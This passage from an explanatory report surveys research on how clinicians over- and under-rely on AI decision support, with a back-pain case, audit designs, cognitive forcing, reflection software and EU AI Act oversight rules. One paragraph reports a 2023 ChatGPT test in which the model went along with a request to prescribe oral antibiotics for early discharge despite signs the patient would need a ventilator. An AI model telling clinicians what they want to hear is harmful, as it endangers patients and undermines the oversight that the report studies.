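Other trials show that wrong recommendations do harm even when the tool is useful on average. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. It also cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

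There is less evidence that clinicians accept a language model's advice because it is what they want to hear. *Black Box Warning* predicts that they will be less likely to challenge such advice, for example when the model names a suitable antibiotic tablet for a patient they hope to discharge early. It cites a test in which ChatGPT accepted a request like this even though the patient was likely to need a ventilator. That was a 2023 model, and newer ones may object more often. Unlike a fixed alert, a chatbot can change its advice depending on how the doctor words the request, so a doctor who wants a particular answer may get it without having to ignore any advice.

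### A back-pain case with several explanations

A decision-support tool from Nijmegen in the Netherlands helps match patients with chronic low back pain to treatments. Each patient fills in questionnaires, and formulas based on earlier patients' results estimate that patient's chances of doing well with surgery, with a combined physical and psychological programme, or with no hospital treatment. The surgeon sees these chances as bars on a screen.

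*Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes a 40-year-old man who had been in pain for more than a year, took morphine and could not work. The pain spread to both legs when he walked more than 500 metres and went away with rest. He tended to lean forward and found walking downhill harder than walking uphill. The tool put his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%. An orthopaedic surgeon discussed the questionnaire with him and sent him to the non-surgical programme, where the pain persisted. A physiotherapist there thought of spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the canal around the spinal nerves. An MRI confirmed it, and three months after surgery the man had no symptoms.

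Haselager and colleagues believe the tool made the surgeon less aware of the symptoms that fitted stenosis. On their account, the surgeon relied on the tool uncritically and anchored on its low estimate. The man's description of his pain could have led the surgeon to suspect stenosis, and a scan could have confirmed it or ruled it out.

The reliance may also have been motivated. Back surgery often has poor results, and according to Haselager and colleagues, surgeons may already be biased against it, and a low estimate makes that bias worse. A surgeon who expected to advise against an operation may have welcomed the 28% estimate and asked no further questions. Or the reliance may have been time-pressured, because the appointment was too short for a full history.

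Forced reliance explains this decision less well, because a surgeon saw the patient and apparently could have ordered a scan. Forced reliance may become more likely for later patients. Haselager and colleagues expect physician assistants, who know less about when surgery helps, to take over the non-surgical consultations. An assistant who can't recognise the signs of stenosis has no good way to check the estimate, and patients already on the non-surgical path are hard to redirect.

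There may have been no overreliance. If the tool is well calibrated, 28 of every 100 patients with this estimate would benefit from surgery, and the man may have been one of them. The estimate would then have been sound, and the mistake would have been to treat it as a diagnosis. The surgeon might also have made the same decision without the tool, since the cause of chronic back pain is unknown in 85% to 90% of patients.

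Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the surgeon suspected before seeing the estimate, how long the appointment lasted, and whether the clinic discouraged going against the tool. The published account omits all of this, along with the man's estimated chances with the other two options. Haselager and colleagues call the case a scenario, so it may not describe one real patient. They use it to argue for software that questions a doctor's decision.

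### Good advice that clinicians ignore

In several studies of clinical tools, clinicians lost more by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed four experiments in *Under what influence*. They report 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the samples they list add up to 314 clinicians. In each experiment, clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own.

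The team measured automation bias by dividing the odds that a clinician gave up a right answer for wrong advice by the odds that the clinician kept it despite the advice. They measured self-anchoring bias by dividing the odds that a clinician kept a wrong answer despite right advice by the odds that the clinician gave it up. A ratio above 1 means the harmful response was more common.

| Task | Clinicians | AI accuracy | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias |
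|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 | 80% | 0.02 | 6.94 |
| ECG | 21 | 70% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Spine X-ray | 7 | 78% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Endoscopy video | 274 | 80% | 0.21 | 1.90 |

In all four tasks, clinicians resisted wrong advice more often than they followed it. In the MRI and endoscopy tasks, they also rejected correct advice more often than they accepted it. The 0.02 for MRI looks doubtful because that study's subgroup values range from 0.03 to 0.58, but these are all well below 1.

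*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports even stronger resistance to advice in an experiment with 223 dermatologists. They judged whether 24 skin lesions were malignant, before and after seeing the assessment of an AI they knew was about 80% accurate. They corrected a wrong answer after right advice in only 10% of cases, and kept a right answer after wrong advice in 86%. Over 5,352 decisions, they kept a wrong answer against right advice 1,245 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice 82 times. Their accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 65%. Following the AI every time would have given them 79%.

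The scoring exaggerates this resistance somewhat. Dermatologists answered on a scale from 0 (benign) to 100 (malignant), and an answer of 41 to 60 counted as wrong for any lesion. A dermatologist who responded to the AI's advice by moving from 30 to 55 on a malignant lesion therefore still counted as having ignored it.

The timing of the advice probably matters more. In all of these experiments, the clinicians gave an answer before they saw the advice, and people tend to keep the answer they already have. The mammography experiment showed the AI's suggestion along with the image. The results may therefore differ because of the procedure, not because radiologists are more gullible than dermatologists.

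*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Participants saw each scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus marks on the image. Rejecting correct advice (underreliance) harmed their performance more than accepting wrong advice, and was associated with high uncertainty. The marks reduced underreliance and helped most with difficult scans that did show bleeding.

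Underreliance can do more harm than overreliance even when clinicians are equally good at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, because a fairly accurate AI is right more often than it is wrong. The dermatologists in Küper's study had 1,384 chances to correct a mistake with the AI's help and 569 chances to be misled by it. If they had missed 30% of the corrections and been misled 30% of the time, they would have made 415 errors through underreliance and 171 through overreliance. A hospital that only warns its staff about automation bias may therefore cause more errors than it prevents.

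### Does experience protect clinicians?

More experienced clinicians tend to follow advice less, which helps when the advice is wrong but hurts when it is right. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists given a wrong suggestion graded 45.5% of images correctly, more than twice the share for inexperienced ones. They still got more than half wrong, and the experts in Tschandl's study were also susceptible to wrong advice.

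Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists with more years of practice trusted the AI less and relied on it less. The reduction in reliance that came through lower trust was tiny, about 0.01 in the weight of advice for every ten years of practice. Experience did not clearly help them use the AI better. Dermatologists with up to five years of practice improved from 63.5% to 64.3% and those with more improved from 64.1% to 65.2%, but the two gains did not differ significantly. Dermatologists who were more inclined to trust technology in general, like those with less experience, tended to accept correct advice more often and resist wrong advice less often.

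In the ECG experiment that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, novices who saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation changed their answer in about a quarter of cases, always to the AI's answer. Experts changed theirs in fewer than one in ten cases. The novices also relied on the AI more appropriately than any other group, presumably because they had more mistakes to correct. In the MRI experiment, sub-specialists had more self-anchoring bias than other specialists, although the estimates overlap.

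Experience can affect which form of overreliance occurs as well as how often. An expert who accepts a wrong mammogram grade could probably have seen the mistake by looking longer, but a trainee might look just as long and still miss it. If no supervisor is available, the trainee has no effective way to check the grade, and the reliance is closer to forced than to uncritical. Experiments that report only years of practice and final answers can't distinguish the two.

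Asking clinicians whether AI has misled them may not help much in detecting automation bias. Saadeh and colleagues cite a 2023 crossover study in which clinicians at all levels of expertise were susceptible to this bias, and nearly half of the errors they made with AI were associated with its misleading influence. All the clinicians interviewed denied that the AI had misled them.

### What simulated studies cannot show

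These studies can show that wrong advice changes clinicians' answers, but not how often it does so in practice, partly because the researchers chose how often the advice was wrong. It was wrong for 30% of the later mammograms and for half of the cases seen by the physicians in Pakistan who received flawed advice. A real tool that was wrong this often would soon lose its users' trust, and clinicians may respond differently to one that is rarely wrong.

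Each case in an experiment also ends with the participant's final answer, whereas in a hospital other people may still catch the mistake. A pharmacist may question a prescription, and in the back-pain case a physiotherapist noticed what the surgeon had missed. A wrong answer in an experiment is therefore not the same as harm to a patient. These safeguards can fail if each person assumes that someone else has checked the advice.

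Simulations also usually leave out workplace pressures. Saadeh and colleagues argue that vendors sell tools as decision support, but that clinicians under pressure to see more patients may use them for "decision substitution". In their example, a program recommends physical therapy at home for a patient who can't walk on level ground and lives up several flights of stairs. Asking about the stairs would reveal the problem, but whether a clinician asks may depend on how many other patients are waiting and what the hospital expects.

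*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that most randomised trials of language models use written cases. That study instead had an AI make suggestions during spoken consultations with simulated patients, while physicians were still asking questions. This matters for overreliance because a written case already contains the evidence against a wrong answer, whereas in a consultation the physician has to find it, and an early suggestion can affect where the physician looks. For example, a physician who receives a suggestion of pneumonia in the first minute may never ask about an old illness that scarred the lung.

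## How can one tell which form is at work, and what helps?

A hospital's records usually show what a program recommended and what the doctor did, but not why the doctor agreed. Any of the four causes can lead to the same decisions, so identifying the cause takes further measurements. The cause matters because the best-tested remedies address uncritical reliance and do little for staff who lack the time, freedom or wish to disagree.

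### What each kind of evidence can separate

If doctors record their judgement before seeing the advice, an auditor can see whether the advice changed it and which advice they would have welcomed. Since answering first can itself reduce reliance, a hospital could instead withhold the advice in a random sample of cases and compare decisions made with and without it. This comparison measures the average effect of the advice, but not its effect in any one case.

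A hospital can test how staff rely on advice by inserting errors on purpose, which Hunter and colleagues call a reliance drill. The hospital knows the right answer in advance and can place similar errors on quiet and busy shifts, but someone who knows about the test must stop any harmful order before it reaches a patient. The inserted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, and staff who find out about the drills may be more careful for a while.

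Logs of viewing time and opened files can show that no check took place. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) suggests that experts could look for signs of inattention in the time stamps of decisions. An approval after two seconds rules out a careful check, but carelessness, overload or a ban on overriding could each explain it. An opened file also doesn't prove that anyone took in its contents.

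Recordings of brain activity or pupil size come closer to measuring mental effort, but they require special equipment and expertise. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, therefore propose a questionnaire on how people reached their decision, for example whether the system helped them compare options. They have not yet validated it. Such answers need to be checked against other evidence, because clinicians can be unaware that advice has misled them.

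Comparing how often staff override the advice on busy and quiet shifts helps to identify time pressure, provided that the cases and staff are comparable. Busy shifts may bring sicker patients or have less experienced staff. A hospital would get better evidence by adding a colleague on randomly chosen shifts and tracking the results for several weeks, because hurried habits can persist through a few quiet days.

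People who follow welcome advice more often than unwelcome advice may have a motive for doing so, although sound prior knowledge can produce the same pattern. Confidential interviews are most useful for finding rules, targets and penalties that the software does not log. Confidentiality matters because staff who fear punishment for overriding the software are unlikely to tell their manager.

The cause of a single decision is very hard to establish. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a court usually examines one failure, but proving a bias requires evidence from many decisions. They expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions under which people worked, because recreating the work as an experiment would probably cost too much.

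### An invented ward

Suppose a program advises a hospital ward on whether each patient is ready to go home. In a month, staff follow 980 of its 1,000 recommendations and override the other 20. This 98% acceptance rate is not alarming in itself, because the 20 overridden recommendations might be the only wrong ones. But if an audit finds that 50 were wrong, staff must have accepted at least 30 of them.

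To find out why, the hospital plants 40 errors in the advice over several months, 20 on quiet shifts and 20 on busy ones. Half wrongly advise sending a patient home, which staff welcome because the ward is short of beds, and half wrongly advise keeping a patient in. The evidence against the advice is always in the patient's notes, one click away. The table shows what the hospital might find under each form of overreliance.

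| Response, out of 20 seeded errors | Uncritical | Time-pressured | Forced | Motivated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the notes, quiet shifts | 3 | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Opened the notes, busy shifts | 3 | 3 | 14 | 8 |
| Overrode the advice, quiet shifts | 2 | 13 | 1 | 8 |
| Overrode the advice, busy shifts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Overrode advice to send home | 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Overrode advice to keep in | 2 | 7 | 1 | 14 |

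Uncritical staff rarely open the notes, even when they have time. Staff who over-rely on the advice because of time pressure check the notes on quiet shifts but not on busy ones. Where reliance is forced, staff usually open the notes but follow the advice anyway. Motivated staff reject most wrong recommendations to keep patients in but accept almost all wrong recommendations to send them home, however busy the shift is.

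The forced pattern might also arise because staff read the evidence and still trust the machine more, which is the strong form of automation bias. To check, the hospital could let staff override freely for a month and seed more errors. If they then overrode 14 out of 20, the rule had been keeping them from overriding. If they still overrode only one, the hospital would need to look for another cause, such as excessive trust or fear that the new freedom would not last.

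Logs can also make forced reliance look like uncritical reliance. If the notes were at another hospital, nobody on the ward would open them, so the auditor must first confirm that staff had access. Staff who know they aren't allowed to override the advice may also stop checking the notes. If managers punish anyone who keeps a patient in hospital, reliance that looks motivated is actually forced.

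Most wards would show a mixture of forms. If staff overrode seven of 20 errors on quiet shifts and three of 20 on busy ones, both habit and time pressure might be contributing, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick decision so the person has to think, for example with a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 online participants. Each participant looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right in 75% of cases.

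In one version, participants gave an answer before seeing the advice. In another, the advice appeared after a 30-second delay, and in the third, participants saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants either saw the advice and an explanation immediately or worked without AI. The table shows the results for meals on which the AI was wrong.

| Result when the AI was wrong | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
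|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient and best replacement | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing undid only part of the harm, since people without AI still did much better on these meals. It also had no clear effect on how often participants adopted the AI's wrong answer in full (26% with forcing, 30% without).

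Forcing did not improve results across all the meals either. Participants got the whole answer right in 33% of cases with forcing and 35% when they saw the advice immediately. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that forcing lowered success with right advice from about 46% to 41%. That drop may be due to chance, but it would cancel out the gain on wrong advice. Forcing is therefore most attractive where accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice.

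Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked or trusted their system more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people least like the designs that reduce overreliance most, although average ratings of trust and preference did not differ significantly between forcing and immediate advice. A hospital that chooses software by user satisfaction could therefore choose the design that protects least against overreliance.

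The benefit may also depend on the person. Among participants who enjoy effortful thinking, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers on misleading meals from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, so the evidence for a difference is mixed.

Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. De Jong (2026) describes a possible reason in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*. In an earlier experiment by his team, participants used cognitive forcing when they felt able to work out the answer, and otherwise relied on the AI. Forcing would then do little for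 people who lack the knowledge to check the AI's advice, though it would help those who can check but don't bother.

### Software that asks questions

Haselager and colleagues, who described the back-pain case, use the term "reflection machine" for software that questions a person's decision. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the questions could cover, drawing on the Socratic method, which uses systematic questioning to expose assumptions. For example, the software could ask whether a doctor would choose the same treatment for a patient five years older. Five medical and educational researchers gave feedback on the taxonomy, but the team did not test whether the questions improve decisions.

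*Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2026) followed with a prototype that copies a back-pain tool already in clinical use and adds five questions. One is whether the prediction changed the clinician's first judgement, and why. Another is based on a small change in the patient's data that would greatly alter the prediction. In one case, surgery's estimated chance of success was 23% for a patient who did not expect to recover, but would have been 46% if the patient had expected to. The question for the clinician is whether they could change that expectation.

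Six spine specialists who saw the prototype doubted that it would help them reflect, because they either already considered factors such as earlier operations or thought them less important. But they thought the questions could be useful as reminders at the end of a tiring day, and for novices who might otherwise just follow the prediction. The interviews did not measure whether anyone rejected wrong advice more often.

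Such software also depends on the data it receives. If a questionnaire does not record that a patient's leg pain goes away with rest, questions based on it will not mention that. A language model can make the questions more varied, but some of the questions it wrote for the team referred to measurements, such as haemoglobin, that were not in the patient data.

### Adapting advice to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested an assistant that intervenes only when a user trusts it very much or very little. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. In each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's advice, answered again, learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Doctors with high trust switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis 26% of the time when it contradicted their first answer,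 compared with 8% for doctors with lower trust.

When trust was above 8, the assistant added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. These counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10–23% across tasks, and total inappropriate reliance, which also includes rejecting correct advice, by 19–36%. In at least one task, participants must therefore also have rejected correct advice less often, which suggests that they became better at judging advice, not just more sceptical. A forced ten-second pause also reduced overreliance among trusting users in the science task.

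The study's largest figure, a 38% reduction in inappropriate reliance, comes from the opposite situation, in which trust was low (4 or lower). The assistant then explained why its answer might be right, and participants rejected correct advice less often. The figure is therefore mainly evidence that such explanations reduce underreliance.

Counter-explanations helped less when the assistant always showed them than when it showed them selectively, and in one setting they left highly trusting users worse off than no intervention. But the assistant could time its interventions only because users reported their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably infer trust from behaviour, and few doctors would fill in a rating after each patient. Participants also learned the right answer straight away, whereas on a ward it may take weeks to emerge, or never emerge.

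### More time, or better use of it

The most direct remedy for time pressure is to give each operator fewer cases. The evidence for adding staff to do this comes mainly from the experiments with deadlines. They make it plausible that lighter workloads would help, but they don't show how many extra nurses a ward would need or how quickly old habits would fade.

A hospital can also choose which advice to check. Suppose ten of 100 recommendations are wrong, staff have time to check 20, and a check always catches an error if there is one. If staff pick 20 at random, they will find two errors on average. If seven of the errors are among the 20 recommendations to which the program assigns the lowest confidence, checking those will find seven in the same time. This method fails if the program assigns high confidence to its mistakes. Staff might then do better to check the decisions that could do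 the most harm.

The traffic-light ratings that helped physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues are a version of this idea. But those physicians didn't have a tight deadline, so the trial doesn't show how well the ratings would work on a crowded ward.

The hospital could also turn the advice off for patients whom staff judge more accurately than the program does. It would first need enough past cases to know which patients these are. Staff would then have less to read and no wrong answer to anchor on, though this benefit is inferred from how anchoring works.

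Asking people to answer before they see the advice also takes time. In the alien experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, it added 14 seconds per puzzle for hurried participants. At that rate, 60 patients would take an extra 14 minutes. If staff aren't given that time, they will either type a token first answer or take the time from something else.

### Permission and means to disagree

Staff who are not allowed to depart from advice need the authority to do so, and an override button alone is not enough. A nurse has little authority if each override counts against a target or takes half an hour of paperwork. A hospital could remove agreement targets, ask for only a one-sentence reason for each override, and promise not to penalise reasonable overrides that turn out badly. These proposals follow from the causes of forced reliance, and their effect on errors would need testing.

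Letting staff override the program can also make results worse if they reject too much correct advice, so they also need evidence that the program has not used, or has used badly. Access to X-rays from other hospitals would let the emergency doctor recognise the old scar. A second program trained on the same data would be less useful, because it might repeat the first one's mistakes.

Practice without the aid is meant to preserve the skill needed to check its advice. Its value is uncertain because the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies had conflicting results on whether that skill fades. Based on the Norwegian figures, less experienced doctors would also find polyps in about three fewer of every 100 examinations if they did them without the aid as practice. Practice on stored recordings would avoid this, and the scores would show whether the doctors' own skill was declining.

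### Changing what agreement is worth

If operators accept advice because they benefit from accepting it, the remedy is to change their incentives. The mixed results of experiments on pay and stakes suggest that incentives work only when people have a practical way to find errors in the advice.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that accountability reduces automation bias in general, but it does not show that accountability stops people from wanting particular advice to be right.

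What the employer measures also matters. A bonus for overall accuracy would pay the two caseworkers in the earlier example the same, although one was inclined to refuse claims. To correct that preference, the employer would have to count wrong refusals and wrong grants separately and set a penalty for each.

Changes to liability can help with one form of overreliance and worsen another. Moving liability to the developer is fairer to doctors who are blamed for advice they could not check, but it gives doctors who could check the advice less reason to do so. A better rule would make doctors liable only for what they could reasonably have checked. Mock-juror experiments show how people assign blame to doctors, but not how doctors would respond to such a rule.

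### When the remedy does not fit

Awareness training is a common response to overreliance, and it can help when people are free to act on it, as the students in Skitka's research were. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnoses more than education did.

Training does not help staff who are not free to override, even if it changes their beliefs. In the earlier model, a doctor facing a penalty of 90 for overriding gains only 10 from catching an error. Suppose training convinces the doctor that the program errs in 15% of cases, three times the true rate. The expected benefit of checking is then 0.15 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.9, still below the 1 needed to make checking worthwhile. In the forced version of the invented ward, staff already opened the notes for 29 of the 40 seeded errors. Training might raise that to 40, but they would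 still override only two. Training could also do harm if managers later used the course certificates to blame the staff.

Time pressure causes a similar mismatch between the problem and the remedy. Health Education England regards the poor understanding of cognitive biases as a gap in clinical training. Better understanding might persuade doctors to use spare time well, but it does not give them more time.

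Other remedies can also fail or do harm. If staff on a ward want to free beds, adding more staff may not change how often they accept bad discharge advice, and giving them more authority to override may lead them to reject more good advice to keep patients in. A hospital that is unsure of the cause could try one change at a time and repeat the seeded test after each, because the effect of a remedy is also evidence about the cause.

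### Do the effects last?

Researchers have tested most interventions in single sessions, as de Jong points out. A participant who is prompted with a question ten times in one afternoon may take it seriously each time, but a doctor who sees it ten times every day may learn to dismiss it, as people do with repeated warnings. De Jong also worries that professionals may come to depend on the prompts and stop questioning the advice on their own.

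Productivity targets add to the problem, because safeguards such as delays and questions slow people down, while employers often buy AI to speed them up. If a competing product gives the same advice without the delay, the employer has a reason to switch. A longer trial would therefore need to record whether staff still used the safeguard after several months, and how they performed without it.

### What Article 14 asks

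The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems or put them on the market to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the system's output, understand its limits, interpret the output, and disregard or override that output in any particular situation.

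These rules do not apply yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education and criminal justice, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date should cover clinical tools that count as medical devices.

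Article 14 deals most directly with uncritical reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will think adding a notice is enough to meet the awareness duty. They argue that the measures must work, because the article requires effective oversight. They also warn that too much emphasis on automation bias could lead overseers to reject good advice. Technical standards might settle what providers must do, but by October 2026 the only finished standard for high-risk systems concerned quality management.

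The power to override addresses part of forced reliance. A provider can build in an override button, but it does not control whether a hospital punishes a nurse for pressing it. Article 26 partly fills this gap. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that it requires hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse who faces dismissal for overriding the system arguably lacks that authority.

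Time pressure is harder to address under the Act. Article 14 does not mention workload, and Laux and Ruschemeier note that the organisation using the system, not the provider, controls it. "Support" in Article 26 could include enough time to check advice, but the article does not say so. Neither article deals specifically with operators who accept advice in order to shift blame or save money, and awareness of automation bias would not remove those motives.

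Enforcement will also be difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess human oversight. An inspector can confirm that a system has a warning and an override button, but would need evidence like that from the invented ward to tell whether they make a difference. Some systems will escape these duties because providers can judge for themselves that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk.

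Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Separate checks may work better than the two-person crews in Skitka's flight simulator if the second person cannot see the first one's answer. However, both people could still make the same mistake if they start from the system's match.
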